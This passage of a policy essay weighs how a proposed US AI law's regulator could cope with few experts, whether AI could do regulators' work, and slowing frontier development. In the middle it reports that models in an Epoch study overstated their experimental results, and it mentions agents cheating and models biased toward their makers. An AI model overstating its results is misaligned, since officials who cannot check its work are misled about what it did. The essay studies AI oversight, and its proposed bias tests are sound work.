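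If the short forecasts are right, the emergency power is the most important part of the SAFE AI draft, because little else would be in force. The Secretary would have hardly any new experts to consult in the summer of 2027, and the order against Fable 5 showed the risk of officials acting without publishing, or perhaps even obtaining, a technical assessment. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a written opinion from the testing centre's existing staff within a day or two of any order. This rule could take effect without an 18-month wait and would require very few extra people.

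### Whether AI can stand in for the missing experts

If AI can do much of a lab's research, it might also do much of a regulator's work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work, so it doesn't mean that Claude had replaced a quarter of the staff. But it suggests that governments can now rent some of the know-how that the expertise argument attributes to the labs' employees.

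In its October study *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still fell short.

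A regulator's staff have to build test environments, rerun a lab's evaluations, search agents' activity records for cheating, and notice when a safety report's conclusion doesn't follow from its data. Much of this is routine engineering and careful reading, and the staff seldom need to invent a training method, so Epoch's result is less discouraging for regulators than for anyone hoping to automate discovery.

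More important here, Epoch found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. An official who couldn't check the experiments would have thought they went better than they did, and would depend on the model as much as an untrained official depends on a lab's report. AI may help 30 experts do the work of a larger team, but a government that used models instead of hiring experts would have nobody to catch such mistakes.

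Labs also keep some of their best models unreleased, so governments can't rent them. A regulator might have to examine a new model with the help of a weaker one, while the lab used its strongest to prepare its case. The weaker model can still run a test or spot a contradiction. Congress could also require labs to let evaluators use the labs' internal models, which would be easier if the evaluators already worked at the labs.

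Relying on the lab's own model would create a different problem, since its advice about the company that made it may not be neutral, even if nobody rigged it. The model might reflect its makers' assumptions and miss the same gap in a safety report that they missed. A rival's model could have its own biases, and using it might expose one lab's secrets to another. The government could avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though such models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

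Officials could measure whether AI models are biased toward their own makers when reviewing reports. They could plant known errors in sample reports attributed to different labs, and see whether each model catches fewer of them in reports attributed to its own maker. They would need a few people who know how to design such a test.

AI speeds up the labs' work as well as the regulator's. If it doubled the output of both, the regulator would have twice as much to examine and would be no closer to catching up.

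### Slowing development to gain time

Some people who expect very capable AI soon would slow its development until the government is ready. Christiano thinks it "pretty likely" that slowing will be necessary in some form. The delay needed depends heavily on how the law is drafted. If AI able to replace the best researchers would otherwise arrive in the second half of 2027, it would have to arrive 12 to 18 months later for a SAFE AI regulator with 30 staff to be ready first. If the regulator's powers began six months after the bill was signed, a delay of six months or less would be enough, so changing that one number in the bill could shorten the slowdown by about a year.

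The SAFE AI draft would let the testing centre slow development by making companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what goes into building new models, and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research. But if the power is among those that start after 18 months, the centre couldn't use it to gain time to prepare.

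A limit also has to be measurable. AISI found that a model's score depends on the token budget, so a lab and a regulator could disagree about whether the model had exceeded a cap on capabilities. Hashim and colleagues mention a cap on the percentage of compute that a lab uses for research and development, which would be easier to check. Inspectors would need records of which chips ran which jobs, and enough skill to recognise research disguised as work for customers. Such inspection is closer to auditing than to building models. The cap is crude, though, because a lab that found a better training method could keep improving its models without exceeding it.

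Any such limit would also require knowing how much AI already contributes to building its successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have the centre track this. Governments currently get most of their figures from the labs.

If the law passes in July 2027, someone else would have to slow development before then. The White House can act within a day, as it did in June, but Hashim and colleagues consider it too capricious to rely on and put more hope in the states. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. California would still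 need its own experts, and several commenters on its 2025 study doubted that it had them.

The labs could also slow down voluntarily. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models now, even if OpenAI and others don't. Amodei, who has publicly called for pacing the frontier, rejected the idea, according to a New York Times article that Hashim and colleagues quote. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks people who have given up on Congress underestimate how quickly it can act. If Congress couldn't act quickly, she argues, the only option left would be persuading the companies to pace themselves, which she calls "a terrible plan".

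Foreign competition is harder to deal with. The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones, so if only American labs stopped for a year, Chinese labs might well overtake them. The Chinese labs might slow down too if they learn partly from American models' outputs, but no government could count on that. *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed, calls for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Each country would need inspectors able to check that the others were keeping to the limits. A slowdown is supposed to give governments time to hire experts, but some of those experts would have to be at work before it began.
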